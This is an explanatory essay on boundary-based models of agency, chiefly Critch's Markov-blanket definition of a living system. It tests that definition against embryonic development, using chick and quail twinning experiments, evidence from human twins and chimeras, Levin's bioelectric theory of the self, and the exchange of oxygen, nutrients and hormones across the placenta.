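# How a Developing Organism Acquires Boundaries, and What This Means for Boundary-Based Models of Agency

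## What a boundary model of an agent is, and why development is a hard case

A newborn child has a skin, its own blood supply and a nervous system that moves its limbs. It developed over about thirty-eight weeks from a fertilized egg, a single cell inside its mother's body. Many philosophers and scientists would call the newborn at least a simple agent, meaning a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Few would say the same of the egg. A separate agent therefore came to exist at some moment, or over some period, between the two, but it is not obvious when, or even what kind of evidence would settle the question.

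The problem is most serious for a family of theories called boundary models of agency. Decision theory and game theory usually describe an agent by its preferences, written as a utility function, and its beliefs, written as probabilities. The theorist assumes that the agent exists and can be told apart from its surroundings. A boundary model instead identifies an agent by its boundary, the part of the world through which nearly all influence between the agent's inside and its environment passes. A cell membrane and human skin are boundaries in this sense, but a boundary need not be a physical surface. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Chris Lakin, 2023) includes the firewall around a computer network and the border of a state among its examples.

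### Conditional independence and the Markov blanket

These models are based on the mathematical idea of conditional independence. Suppose a garden sprinkler's controller has only one input, the reading from a moisture sensor in the soil. The sensor reads "wet" after nine rainy nights in ten and after one dry night in ten. In the morning the controller starts the sprinkler 95% of the time when the reading is "dry" and, because of an occasional fault, 5% of the time when it is "wet". The sprinkler therefore runs after 14% of rainy nights and 86% of dry ones, so anyone who knows last night's weather can make a good guess about whether it will run. But knowing the weather doesn't improve the guess of someone who has already seen the reading, because after a "wet" reading the chance is 5% whether it rained or not.

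Rain and sprinkler are conditionally independent given the reading. In the notation of Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, two variables x₁ and x₂ are conditionally independent given a third, x₃, if

p(x₁, x₂ | x₃) = p(x₁ | x₃) · p(x₂ | x₃).

A Markov blanket for a variable, or for a group of variables, is a set of other variables whose values, once known, leave nothing else in the model that would improve a prediction of that variable or group. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for use with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the ones that depend directly on it. In such a diagram, the smallest blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket has to include these other causes because, once a shared effect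 is known, learning about one cause can change a prediction about another. For example, rain and a neighbour's hose can each wet a lawn, and the two are unrelated, but someone who finds the lawn wet and learns that the neighbour was away will think rain more likely.

Pearl's blanket is a property of a model. Since about 2012, the neuroscientist Karl Friston has used the term for the real boundary of an organism. His free energy principle holds that systems that persist behind a Markov blanket behave as if they were inferring the causes of their sensations. Bruineberg and colleagues call the two ideas "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets", and complain that much of the literature conflates them. Anyone who asserts that a Friston blanket exists needs premises about the world that the mathematics does not supply. So a researcher who finds a Markov blanket in a statistical model of a ten-day-old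 embryo has learned that certain variables screen off certain others, but not that a new individual exists.

### Critch's definition of a living system

The most explicit boundary model comes from Andrew Critch, a researcher in AI safety. He had problems in that field in mind, such as how to confine an AI system, but what Critch (2022) defines in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* is a living system or organism of any kind. It has four properties:

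- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) One subsystem of it, the boundary, approximately separates another, the viscera, from the rest of the world. The separation is causal: inside and outside affect each other almost entirely by way of the boundary.
- (c) The state of the boundary divides into active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry influence inward.
- (d) Boundary and viscera together carry out a decision-making process, and this process perpetuates properties (a) to (d).

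To make this precise, Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state depends, with some randomness, only on the one before it. He then divides the state of the whole world into four parts: the states of the viscera (V), the active boundary (A), the passive boundary (P) and the environment (E). A and P correspond roughly to actions and perceptions. This division, or factorization, must be exact, so each state of the world matches one combination of V, A, P and E, with nothing left out or counted twice. Together the four parts cover every detail of the world, rather than summarizing or modeling it, and they need not occupy distinct regions of space.

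*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gives a simpler account, using light as an example. Light is part of the environment. It activates the eyes, which are part of the boundary, and the eyes send signals to the brain, which is inside. In the other direction, other people read a person's words and gestures rather than the person's mind.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked on a related formalism, praised the proposal warmly but objected to the split between A and P. In a comment under Critch's post, he doubted that every feature of a boundary falls naturally on one side. Critch answered that one could measure how far the viscera and the environment each control a feature, using the Shapley value (a rule from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result), and assign the feature to A or P accordingly. Garrabrant agreed that this produces a clean division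 by definition, but expected that some features would still seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. The placenta, which neither man mentioned, is an obvious candidate because it forms from both the embryo's tissue and the mother's.

### Infiltration, exfiltration and the decision rule

No real boundary is perfect, so Critch needs a measure of leakage. He uses conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z). This is the average number of bits by which knowledge of Y improves a prediction of X for someone who already knows Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. With a prime for the next time step, Critch's two measures are:

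Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

"Agg" stands for any reasonable way of combining the values from successive time steps into one number, such as taking their average or maximum. Infiltration measures how much the present state of the environment helps to predict a system's next viscera and action, for an observer who already knows its present viscera, action and perception. If it helps at all, some influence is getting in without passing through P. Exfiltration measures how much the hidden state of the viscera helps to predict the next perception and environment, for an observer who already knows the present boundary and environment. When both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

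In the garden, rain seeping into the controller and shorting its wiring would be infiltration, because knowing the weather would then help someone predict what the sprinkler does even if they had already read the sensor. Lakin's examples for humans include an airborne virus, which affects a person in ways the person cannot control, and the faint electrical activity that escapes from the brain.

Infiltration measures only the environmental influence on a system that P does not register, not the environment's total effect. Suppose a coin toss in the environment fixes one feature of a system's next inner state. If P contains no information about the toss, the infiltration at that step is one bit. If P already registers the toss, the infiltration is zero, though the coin affects the system just as much. A system can therefore depend on its surroundings for everything and still have an intact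 boundary, provided that the dependence runs through P. On this definition, the fact that a fetus gets all its oxygen and food from its mother does not by itself count against its having a boundary.

The opposite mistake is to take low infiltration as proof of an effective boundary. Critch computes both quantities under a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, so they depend on what tends to happen as well as on how the system is built. The temperature of the womb varies little, and something that hardly varies carries hardly any information, so low infiltration might show only that the surroundings were steady, even if the boundary would let changes through. Critch does not discuss this case, but it follows from his formula.

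The decision rule connects leakage with behaviour. It is a function r that takes the present V, A and P and returns a probability for each possible combination of next viscera and next action:

r : V × A × P → Δ(V × A)

Here Δ means "probability distributions over". The next viscera and action may also depend on E, which the rule ignores. Critch points out that a rule can therefore be exactly right only if infiltration is zero. One of the two measures of error he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise, in bits, from forecasting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. By a standard identity of information theory, the smallest such error that any decision rule can achieve at a given step, averaged over the states the world passes through, equals the infiltration at that step. Infiltration is roughly the part of a system's behaviour that can't be predicted from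 the system alone.

A decision rule can fit well even when the decisions it describes are bad. An animal that reliably does something foolish has an accurate decision rule for as long as it lasts, but part (d) requires it to last. Critch calls a rule a good fit for an interval of time if its accumulated error over that interval is small. This implies that the boundary stays mostly intact and that the system's own choices do not ruin the rule's later accuracy. He defines a matching "situation rule" for the environment, which works when exfiltration is small and the surroundings remain "sufficiently hospitable". An organism survives only while both rules continue to hold.

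Critch proposed boundaries as more basic than preferences because outsiders can check them. An observer can in principle find a boundary by measuring which variables carry information about which others, but has to guess at preferences from behaviour. He suggests, as explicit speculation, that parties who want very different things could therefore still agree on where each one's boundary lies, and use boundaries as common ground in their dealings.

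### Why development is a hard case

Part (d) describes a system that perpetuates a boundary it already has. This description suits an adult, who eats, heals cuts and keeps away from cliffs, but it places no condition on how the boundary first formed. Critch remarks that the definition is somewhat circular, since a system survives by preserving the sense in which it is a system. He compares this to a fixed point, a state that reproduces itself. Knowing that a state reproduces itself does not explain how a system first reached it.

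If a decision rule fits a child well over the month after birth, and we extend the interval back a month at a time, the rule will eventually stop fitting, because an early enough embryo has no limbs or senses yet. We could then look for a different rule that assigns different variables to V, A and P. We can use the definition to test each rule, but it does not connect the rules to one another or identify the change that made the later one apply.

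The fertilized egg already has a boundary. It is a living cell with a membrane, and it plausibly satisfies all four parts of the definition as a cell. A few days later there are dozens of cells, each with its own membrane, and at some later stage there is a boundary around the whole. A account of development therefore has to explain how many small bounded systems come to share one large boundary. Throughout this process the mother's body supplies warmth, food and protection, so much of the work of sustaining the embryo happens in what Critch's scheme would label E. He allows for hospitable surroundings, which every organism needs, but his definition leaves open how much of the work they can do before the system no longer counts as perpetuating itself.

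The philosopher Kathryn Nave would extend the problem from embryos to all living things. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (Nave, 2022) argues that living things, unlike machines, continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, and that a stable Markov blanket is not a feature of an organism. This objection is weaker against Critch than against a theory that ties the boundary to particular pieces of matter, since part (d) is about a process that maintains a boundary, and replacing worn-out skin could be part of that process. Still, an adult's skin grows back under the direction of a body that already exists, while an embryo has no earlier version of itself to restore.

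Development also makes it harder to assume that a single factorization holds throughout. Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the boundary the Markov property picks out in living things is neither unique nor stationary. A comment on Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) adds that one has to know where an agent is before one can say which variables make up its blanket.

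People who work on boundary models have asked how boundaries originate. A reader commenting on Critch's post gave the example of a baby, which grows inside its mother and establishes boundaries gradually. Perhaps it has none just before conception and full ones at age ten, fifteen or twenty. The reader asked how a theory should explain the way these boundaries come to exist, but nobody in the exchange worked out an answer. The researcher John Wentworth put a more general version of the question on a list of open problems, which Lakin's compilation reproduces. He asked whether boundaries exist by default in complex systems or appear only under some pressure such as natural selection, and whether one could calculate how much order it takes to create a new boundary or maintain an old one. If creating a boundary took a different amount of order from maintaining one, that would be a reason to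 treat the two as separate problems, which Critch's definition does not do.

### The stages of development, and three different questions

The table lists the main stages at which someone might claim that a separate being begins. Its dates are approximate and are counted from fertilization. Doctors usually count from the first day of the mother's last menstrual period, which makes each figure for pregnancy about two weeks higher.

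| Stage | Time after fertilization | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilization | Day 0 | Egg and sperm fuse into a single cell |
| Implantation | Days 6 to 12 | The embryo attaches to the lining of the womb and sinks into it |
| Gastrulation | Week 3 | The embryo forms its main cell layers and its body axis |
| Placental circulation | Weeks 4 to 10 | The embryo's blood begins to circulate through the early placenta; later the mother's blood flows freely around the placental tissue |
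| First movements | Weeks 5 to 7 | Ultrasound can show small movements; the mother usually feels none until about two months later or more |
| Limit of viability | Weeks 20 to 22 | Some infants born at this stage survive with intensive care |
| Birth | About week 38 | The infant breathes, and its circulation through the placenta ends |
| First two years | To 24 months after birth | The child learns to reach, walk and speak |

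Much of the disagreement over which row matters comes from treating several questions as one. *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (2025) makes this point about when an embryo is a person. Someone may think abortion at five months is immoral but should be legal out of respect for the mother's bodily autonomy, so there is no single answer to whether they regard the embryo as a person. Even setting morality and law aside, "when is there a separate being?" can mean at least three things.

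Asking whether an organism has a boundary can mean asking whether there is one connected physical body with a surface that separates it from its surroundings. Implantation, placental circulation and birth all bear on that question. But a body may be neither alive nor an agent. A rock has reasonably clear boundaries, as *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* observes, but describing it as an agent is not useful.

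The question can also be about organisms, namely whether there is one living system whose parts work together to keep the whole alive. The early rows matter more for this question, above all fertilization and gastrulation. Critch's definition addresses this version of the question most directly. Critch deliberately avoids the word "agent", reasoning that living systems are often not very agentic even when it makes sense to credit them with preferences.

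The question about agents is whether there is one controller, a system whose own inner state and perceptions largely settle what it does next. The first movements and the two years after birth are both relevant, though a twitch may involve very little control. In adults too, the number of agents can differ from the number of bodies or organisms. Conjoined twins with two brains share a connected body but are two agents. A patient under general anaesthetic is still one body and one organism, but does nothing that anyone would call acting. A boundary model that defines an organism therefore needs something more to identify when an agent begins. The decision rule is the natural place to look for it, because the rule covers everything from a cell's chemistry to a child reaching for a cup but doesn't mark where agency starts.

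The limit of viability fits none of the three questions well, although it is important in medicine and law. It has moved earlier by several weeks since the 1970s because neonatal intensive care improved, while fetuses themselves have changed little. In Critch's terms, doctors became able to make the environment, E, more hospitable.

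## How an early embryo settles how many individuals it is

A fertilized human egg usually develops into one child, but occasionally into two. Jin, Han and Zenker (2024), in *Cellular mechanisms of monozygotic twinning*, put the natural rate of identical twinning at about 0.4%. Fertilization gives the embryo its genome, but how many individuals will carry that genome remains unsettled for days while the cells multiply.

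Not all animals develop this way. In amphibians and most invertebrates, the contents of the egg vary from one side to the other, so the cells it divides into inherit different materials, and some soon lose the ability to form certain tissues. *Determination of embryonic polarity* (2004) gives the example of an amphibian embryo separated into back and belly halves after its third cell division. The back half forms part of a body axis, while the belly half forms only belly tissues, such as blood and skin. Birds and mammals stay flexible for longer. Biologists can take apart the inner cells of an early mouse embryo and reassemble them, or combine cells from different embryos, and still get one normal embryo. *The transcription factor Pitx2 positions the embryonic axis and regulates twinning* (Torlopp, Khan and colleagues, 2014) describes armadillo species whose embryos split naturally when they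 already have many cells, producing four or eight young from a single egg.

### Cutting a bird embryo

Most of the experimental evidence comes from birds, whose embryos develop outside the mother and can survive surgery. An early chick embryo, the blastoderm, is a flat disc about 3 mm across that lies on the yolk and may contain 20,000 to 50,000 cells. The first visible part of the body is the primitive streak, a line of cells that grows inward from the edge of the disc at the future tail end. Gastrulation takes place along this line, and each streak normally lays down one body axis.

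If a researcher cuts the disc into pieces before the streak appears, each piece can form a small, complete embryo. Lutz reported this in 1949, and Spratt and Haas in 1960. According to Torlopp and colleagues, experimenters have obtained up to eight embryos from one blastoderm.

*Determination of embryonic polarity* repeated the simplest version, cutting chick blastoderms across the future body axis and growing the halves separately. The tail-end half formed an axis in 93 of 98 cases, on the normal schedule. The head-end half never forms one in an intact embryo, but on its own it did so in almost 60% of cases, at least eight hours late. The first sign was Vg1, a signalling protein normally found only at the tail end, which appeared at one corner of the new edge nine hours after the cut. A streak followed after 15 to 18 hours.

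Cells from one egg can make eight bodies, but cells from several eggs can also combine into one. Composite discs made of matching wedges from four or more donors develop a single axis, which starts at the margin of any one of the wedges.

### How one axis suppresses its rivals

Nearly every part of the margin can start an axis, but in an intact embryo only one part does. The usual explanation is that whichever region starts first suppresses the others. Torlopp and colleagues found that a gene called *Pitx2* switches on Vg1 at the tail-end margin. Vg1 triggers signals that start a streak next to it and an influence that spreads across the disc and stops other regions from starting one. A cut blocks this influence, so the isolated region can start a streak of its own.

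The 2004 experiments timed the spread by placing pellets of Vg1-producing cells on opposite sides of the disc. When both pellets went in together, 57% of embryos formed two streaks. When the second pellet went in five hours after the first, 61% did. After a six-hour delay, only 15% did, and most embryos had only the streak from the first pellet. The influence therefore takes less than six hours to cross the disc.

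That is fast for a drifting molecule. Caldarelli, Chamolly and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organized tissue mechanics underlie embryonic regulation*, estimate that a small protein would need about eight hours to diffuse the 2 mm from the tail end of the margin to the head end, whereas cells in a separated piece start to change their gene activity within about three. They argue that mechanical tension carries the influence. In quail embryos, a ring of contracting protein cables runs around the margin and pulls hardest at the tail end. In their model, tissue that is shortening becomes more contractile and tissue that is stretching becomes less so. If c is the contractility at a point on the ring and T is the tension, then in the simplest version

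rate of stretching ∝ T − c

Points on the ring shorten and strengthen where c is greater than T, and stretch and weaken where c is less than T. In an idealized ring of constant total length, the shortening and stretching must cancel out, so T equals the average of c around the ring. When one region strengthens, it therefore raises the level of c that every other region must exceed to strengthen too. The tail end starts out stronger, and the gap between it and the rest of the ring widens. In real tissue, drag from the surrounding cells limits how far the tension reaches.

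Caldarelli and colleagues tested the model by halving quail blastoderms with a laser. At first, contrary to the model, none of eight head-end halves formed a streak. The outer edge of the disc was still crawling outward over the yolk membrane and stretching the tissue. When they cut the halves free of that edge, new centres of contraction appeared within one to two hours, the gene for GDF1 (another name for Vg1) was active by 4.5 hours, and all five halves formed streaks, with three forming two each. A drug that weakens contraction prevented this in all four halves that received it.

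A wound might trigger changes of its own, so the experimenters also tried a method without cutting. They laid a hair or a fine nylon wire across the disc, and its friction slowed the tissue beneath. In 33 of 34 embryos, extra streaks formed on the head-end side of the hair while the original streak kept developing at the tail end. The experimenters did not add or remove any cells, so this is good evidence that the number of axes depends on what passes between regions.

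Lee, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation of long-range BMP gradients and embryonic polarity*, propose that calcium activity carries the signal instead. In chick embryos, bursts of this activity spread along the margin through gap junctions, channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells and let ions and small molecules through. Near the streak, the activity is high and holds down BMP, a protein that blocks streak formation. On the far side the activity is low, so BMP stays high and no second streak can start there. When the researchers removed a small block of margin on the left and another on the right, one extra streak tended to form. When they also removed a block at the head end, two tended to form. Blocking calcium activity with beads carrying a chemical had much the same effect as the pair of gaps. When the researchers made cells beside a gap produce the margin's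 type of gap-junction protein, the signal could travel around the gap, and fewer extra streaks formed.

A missing block of margin interrupts both tension and calcium, so we can't tell from the gaps alone which explanation is right. It is hard to explain the detour by tension, or the effect of the hair by calcium unless the hair also disturbs the channels underneath. Both mechanisms may operate together.

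The two species also differ for unexplained reasons. Chick head-end halves often form an axis while still attached to the spreading edge, but the quail halves did not. Slanted cuts might explain part of this, since quail halves that included some of the contracting tail-end region did form streaks. But Torlopp and colleagues checked that their chick cuts ran at right angles to the axis and still found Vg1 at one corner within seven hours. *Advances in mechanochemical modelling of vertebrate gastrulation* describes a related disagreement between models. The quail model has a tense ring that shields the embryo from stretching, while the chick model has contraction throughout the embryonic area.

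An embryo seems to need suppression to become even one individual, not only to avoid becoming several. Lee (2026), in *Effect of inhibition of bone morphogenetic protein signaling pathway by dorsomorphin*, soaked whole chick embryos in a drug that blocks BMP. At low doses they developed normally. At the highest doses most of them formed a ring of streak-like tissue around the disc and no streak at all. Lee, Hastings and colleagues (2022), in *‘Neighbourhood watch’ model*, had found that cells place the axis by responding to differences between their own signals and their neighbours', not to absolute levels. This suggests why no streak formed, since no region stands out if the drug removes the inhibitor everywhere.

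The number of individuals becomes fixed in two steps. Soon after the primitive streak appears, a graft of Vg1 at the head end of an intact chick embryo produces no second streak (0 of 21 attempts). If the experimenter first removes the half with the streak, the same graft produces a streak in 8 of 26 cases, so the tissue could still form one but was suppressed in the intact embryo. A few hours later, the graft fails even in isolated halves (0 of 22), because the tissue has lost the ability to form a streak.

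### Twins, conjoined twins and chimeras in humans

Nobody can run these experiments on human embryos in the womb, so the human evidence comes mainly from twins. In 1955 the embryologist George Corner proposed that researchers could use the membranes around twins to tell when the embryo split. The chorion is the outer membrane, which contributes to the placenta, and the amnion is the inner one, which holds the fluid around the fetus. Twins should share any membrane that formed before the split and have separate copies of any that formed after it.

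Corner's timetable became standard in textbooks, though *New insights into the (epi)genetics of twinning* notes that nobody had demonstrated it empirically. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis*, tested it with DNA from 22 pairs of identical twins and one set of triplets. Cells pick up roughly one new mutation per division and pass it to their descendants, so the mutations can be used to reconstruct the cells' family tree. If an embryo splits when it has only a few cells, one twin may descend from a single branch of the tree, whereas if it splits when it has many well-mixed cells, both twins should contain the same branches in similar proportions.

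| Membranes | Approximate share of identical twins | Day of splitting in Corner's timetable | Pairs with a similar mix of branches in both twins (Yoon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chorions, two amnions | One third | Days 0 to 3 | 1 of 7 |
| One chorion, two amnions | Two thirds | Days 4 to 8 | 1 of 7 |
| One chorion, one amnion | 1% | Days 8 to 13 | 7 of 8 |
| Conjoined twins | Very rare | After day 13 | Not in the study |

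The later part of Corner's timetable fit the data well. Twins who shared an amnion nearly always had the same mix, as expected if they separated late. But the number of chorions made no difference, although the timetable has two-chorion twins splitting several days before one-chorion twins. In ten of the 22 pairs, one twin came entirely from a branch that was only part of the other twin's ancestry, and that twin's founding cell arose about five cell divisions later than the other's.

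The sample is small, and Yoon and colleagues warn that the cell lineages may not separate at the same time as the embryo physically splits. Neither view easily explains the two-chorion pair with a similar mix. Either these twins split later than Corner allowed, or an early embryo happened to divide its few cells evenly.

Evidence from fertility clinics challenges Corner's timetable more directly. Doctors now often transfer a single embryo at the blastocyst stage, when it is a hollow ball of cells about five days old. The timetable implies that it is by then too late for twins with separate chorions to form. Jin and colleagues collect reports of such twins, including some in which genetic tests ruled out a second egg. They also describe forces that could separate the inner cells, which form the fetus, as the blastocyst fills with fluid or squeezes through a small hole in its shell. Loosely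 attached cells separate more easily. In one comparison, transfers of blastocysts with poorer-quality inner cells led to identical twins in 1.38% of births, compared with 0.38% for other blastocysts.

A few researchers reject the idea that twins form when an embryo splits. *Two is a Crowd*, a review of conjoined twinning, describes Gonzalo Herranz's alternative, in which the fertilized egg's first division produces two new zygotes rather than two parts of one embryo, and twins share membranes only because the membranes later fuse. Herranz argued partly that two embryos were unlikely to coexist inside a single shell. *Lab partners* has since described twin blastocysts in one shell in small ruminants. This weakens his argument but doesn't show when human twins arise.

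Researchers can observe part of this process in stem-cell models. Luijkx and colleagues (2024), in *Monochorionic twinning in bioengineered human embryo models*, grew large numbers of "twin blastoids", blastocyst-like structures with two inner cell clusters inside one outer layer. Jin and colleagues cite this kind of model as confirmation that the inner cells can separate while the cavity forms. But one of the researchers told Advanced Science News, in *How do identical twins form*, that a blastoid doesn't start as a fertilized egg that divides repeatedly, and that the growing conditions may themselves affect how often twins appear. Lee and colleagues tested the calcium mechanism in another model, small clumps of human stem cells that develop a rough body axis. A drug that blocks calcium release raised the activity of genes for three tissue types throughout the clump, much as it enlarged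 or multiplied the streak in chicks. This supports a shared mechanism, but the test measured gene activity, not the number of axes.

Sometimes an embryo splits incompletely, producing conjoined twins. UNSW Embryology's *Abnormal Development* gives a rate of one conjoined pair in 50,000 pregnancies and one in 250,000 live births, and dates the incomplete split to 13 to 14 days, when the human primitive streak appears. By analogy with the bird experiments, conjoined twins could be two axes that formed in undivided tissue because neither suppressed the other, though nobody has observed this in a human embryo. Twinning seems to become impossible soon after the streak appears, which is one reason some philosophers hold that a human being begins at gastrulation.

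Fusion can also reduce the number of individuals. Doctors occasionally find chimeras, people with two genetically distinct populations of cells, and attribute some cases to the merging of two early embryos. This merging is the human counterpart of assembling chick discs from wedges. Other chimeras are twins who stayed separate but exchanged cells. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-genome sequences reveal zygotic composition in chimeric twins*, studied twins from two eggs who had swapped cells through a shared placenta. In their later study of identical twins, all 11 pairs who shared a chorion and had blood samples available had mixed blood, with one twin supplying 56% to 83% of the white cells. These twins are two individuals, so having only one's own cells can't be what makes someone an individual.

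### Levin's boundary of the self

The biologist Michael Levin has built a general theory around cases like these. According to *Collective intelligence* (2024), we call a blastoderm of many thousands of cells "one embryo" because the cells are aligned. They share a physical orientation and cooperate to build one particular anatomy, correcting for disturbances along the way. If scratches divide the blastoderm into islands of cells, each island builds its own embryo, because the islands cannot influence one another until the scratches heal.

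*The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) explains how cells become aligned. A cell normally receives signals at receptors on its surface, where they register as coming from outside. A gap junction lets molecules and electrical current pass directly between the interiors of two cells, with nothing to mark which cell they came from. An event in one cell then leaves a trace in both, and neither can easily act on information that the other lacks. Large networks of such cells can store voltage patterns across a tissue and use them to guide growth. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, calls these networks "cognitive glue". He regards cancer as the reverse process, in which cells disconnect from the network and again treat the rest of the body as surroundings.

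In Critch's terms, whatever enters a cell through gap junctions is infiltration unless we count the channels as part of the cell's passive boundary. Levin proposes that when enough passes between cells this way, the group is a better unit than the single cell.

Levin defines a self by its goals. A goal, in his sense, is any state that a system works to reach or restore, so a cell that keeps its acidity steady has one. He measures a self by how far away in space and time it can sense, remember, predict and try to change events. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it over the next few minutes. A dog's goals cover a larger territory and a longer period, and a person can work toward something that will happen on another continent or after their own death. Levin draws this range as a "cognitive light cone", after the diagram physicists use for the events that can affect, or be affected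 by, a given event. When cells join to build a limb, they pursue a goal far larger than any one of them, so on his account they form a larger self.

The bird experiments support part of this by showing that the number of embryos depends on interaction, since cells that would have made one body make several when something interrupts it. If Lee and colleagues are right, gap junctions carry some of the influence. These findings can be described without the word "self", which adds the claim that the tissue pursues a goal. The best evidence for that claim is that a damaged embryo corrects its proportions. In an intact quail embryo, the contracting region takes up about 37% of the margin. Caldarelli and colleagues found the same proportion in tail-end halves, so a half-sized disc makes a small but well-proportioned embryo.

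But their model reproduces this result without representing the finished anatomy. The contracting region grows when tension along the margin is too low and shrinks when it is too high. If the cut edge fails to reattach to the yolk membrane, tension can't build up again, the contracting region spreads to about 65% of the margin, and the embryo comes out badly proportioned. Levin can reply that the tissue, like a thermostat, has a goal in his sense. That is consistent, but it makes "goal" another name for the feedback that Caldarelli and colleagues had already described. His account would add more if it predicted which anatomy a tissue will restore after a disturbance whose outcome the mechanical model gets wrong.

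His measure is also better suited to measuring the size of a self than to counting selves. To apply it, we first need to know which cells share a goal. In a blastoderm, we learn this by seeing which cells end up in the same embryo, and laying a hair across the disc changes which ones do.

Critch's measure of leakage has a related problem. Suppose we draw a boundary around the head-end half of an uncut blastoderm and count its edge, where tension and calcium signals arrive, as part of P. Infiltration could then be low, because the suppressing influence enters through P, and the half would look as well bounded as a separate embryo. To tell the two apart we need part (d), the condition that the half maintains itself as a unit. In the intact disc it does not, because its tissue flows toward the tail end, where another region is building the streak. Once a cut or a hair interrupts the suppression,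 the same tissue builds its own axis.

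## What passes between mother and fetus, and what changes at birth

For about six days after fertilization, a human embryo drifts down the fallopian tube and into the womb without attaching to anything. In that narrow sense, it is more separate from its mother than it will be again until birth. At implantation, it sinks into the lining of the womb, and tissue from both of them grows into the placenta. Physical separateness therefore drops sharply at this stage rather than rising steadily throughout development. For the rest of pregnancy, the placenta keeps the mother's and fetus's bloodstreams apart while letting nearly everything the fetus needs pass between them.

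### How the placenta forms

At implantation the outer cells of the embryo, called the trophoblast, form two layers. The inner layer, the cytotrophoblast, consists of separate cells that keep dividing. Some of them fuse to make the outer layer, the syncytiotrophoblast, a continuous sheet with many nuclei and no membranes between them. *Oxidative Stress and Placental Pathogenesis* dates the first circulation between womb and placenta to about the ninth day, when small maternal blood vessels open into spaces beside this tissue.

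The trophoblast then grows into villi, branching projections that contain the fetus's blood vessels. Most villi hang free in a space full of the mother's blood, while others fasten the placenta to the wall of the womb. The mother contributes the decidua (the altered lining of the womb) and the arteries that feed the space. Trophoblast cells migrate into these arteries, replace part of their walls and widen them. Plugs of these cells hold back much of the mother's blood until near the end of the third month. At term, according to *Beyond traditional models*, the placenta is a disc 15 to 20 cm across that weighs 500 to 600 g. Its villi branch so finely that their total surface is more than 10 square metres.

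In some mammals, several layers of maternal tissue lie between the mother's bloodstream and the fetus's, as Nuño de la Rosa, Pavličev and Etxeberria (2021) point out in *Pregnant Females as Historical Individuals*. In humans, the mother's blood leaves her vessels and washes directly over the villi. *Placental and fetal consequences of maternal selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor use* lists the layers between her blood and the fetus's: the syncytiotrophoblast, the cytotrophoblast, a thin bed of connective tissue, and the wall of a fetal capillary. All of these come from the embryo, so the wall between the two bloodstreams is fetal tissue, with no matching maternal wall.

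### What crosses between the two bloodstreams

Oxygen and carbon dioxide cross the placenta by diffusion. Fetal haemoglobin binds oxygen more tightly than the adult form, which helps the fetus take up oxygen from maternal blood that has already lost some of it.

Glucose also moves from the higher concentration to the lower, through carrier proteins. Holme, Roland and colleagues (2015), in *Placental Glucose Transfer*, measured this in 40 healthy women during planned caesareans at term, taking blood from the vessels that enter and leave the placenta on each side. On average, glucose fell by 0.29 mmol per litre as the mother's blood passed through the womb and rose by 0.38 mmol per litre as the fetus's blood passed through the placenta. The mother's smaller fall can still supply more glucose than the fetus gains, because more blood flows on her side. The placenta burns some of that glucose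 itself.

Amino acids, the components of proteins, mostly have to be actively pumped into the fetus, because their concentration is higher there than in the mother. In about 160 pregnancies, *Uptake and release of amino acids in the fetal-placental unit* found that leucine rose by a median of 12.6 µmol per litre as fetal blood passed through the placenta. On the mother's side it fell by only 1.7 µmol per litre, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero until they corrected for water that also crosses. They found no clear change in methionine on either side. A fetus can't grow without methionine, so single blood samples can evidently miss a slow transfer that adds up over months.

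The fetus also influences the mother, mainly through hormones. *The Placenta and the Integration of Mother and Fetus*, a teaching supplement from Oxford University Press, describes several that the trophoblast makes. One, human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), keeps the mother's ovary producing progesterone, without which the early pregnancy would end. Another, placental lactogen, makes her body less sensitive to insulin, so more glucose stays in her blood and can reach the fetus. Her heart comes to pump about 40% more blood per minute, and her blood volume grows by about 30%.

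The mother's glucose crosses the placenta, but very little of her insulin does. If her blood sugar is too high, the fetus's pancreas produces extra insulin, and the fetus often grows unusually large. A fetus in late pregnancy thus regulates its own blood sugar, but it controls the supply of glucose only indirectly.

Most large proteins do not cross the placenta. The main exception is immunoglobulin G (IgG), the most common type of antibody in blood. A receptor in the syncytiotrophoblast binds IgG from the mother and carries it across to the fetus. Transfer is slow at first, but the fetus has roughly half its mother's concentration around the thirtieth week of pregnancy and usually more than she does at term. Alcohol, nicotine, many medicines and a few viruses also cross the placenta and can do lasting damage.

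### Four places to draw the fetus's edge

Anyone who wants to say where the fetus stops has several surfaces to choose from, and each of them cuts through something.

| Surface | What lies inside it | What it cuts through |
|---|---|---|
| The skin and the lining of the gut, closed off at the navel | The body of the future newborn | Two arteries and a vein, through which the fetus's blood leaves its body and returns |
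| The cord, a few centimetres from the navel | The same body, plus a stump that later dries and falls off | The same vessels and the jelly around them, at a point with no natural mark |
| The membranes around the fluid | The body, the fluid and most of the cord | The fetal face of the placenta, where the vessels run on into the villi |
| The maternal side of the placenta | Everything that grew from the fertilized egg, with some of the mother's blood and tissue | Connective tissue that joins the two, and the mother's arteries and veins |

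The skin will be the child's surface after birth, but a boundary drawn there before birth leaves out the placenta and cord, which the fetus is using and which grew from the same fertilized egg. The fetus's heart constantly pumps blood through the cord to the placenta and back, and late in pregnancy about a third of the fetus's blood is in the placenta at any moment. The placenta also does the work of the fetus's lungs and much of the work of its kidneys.

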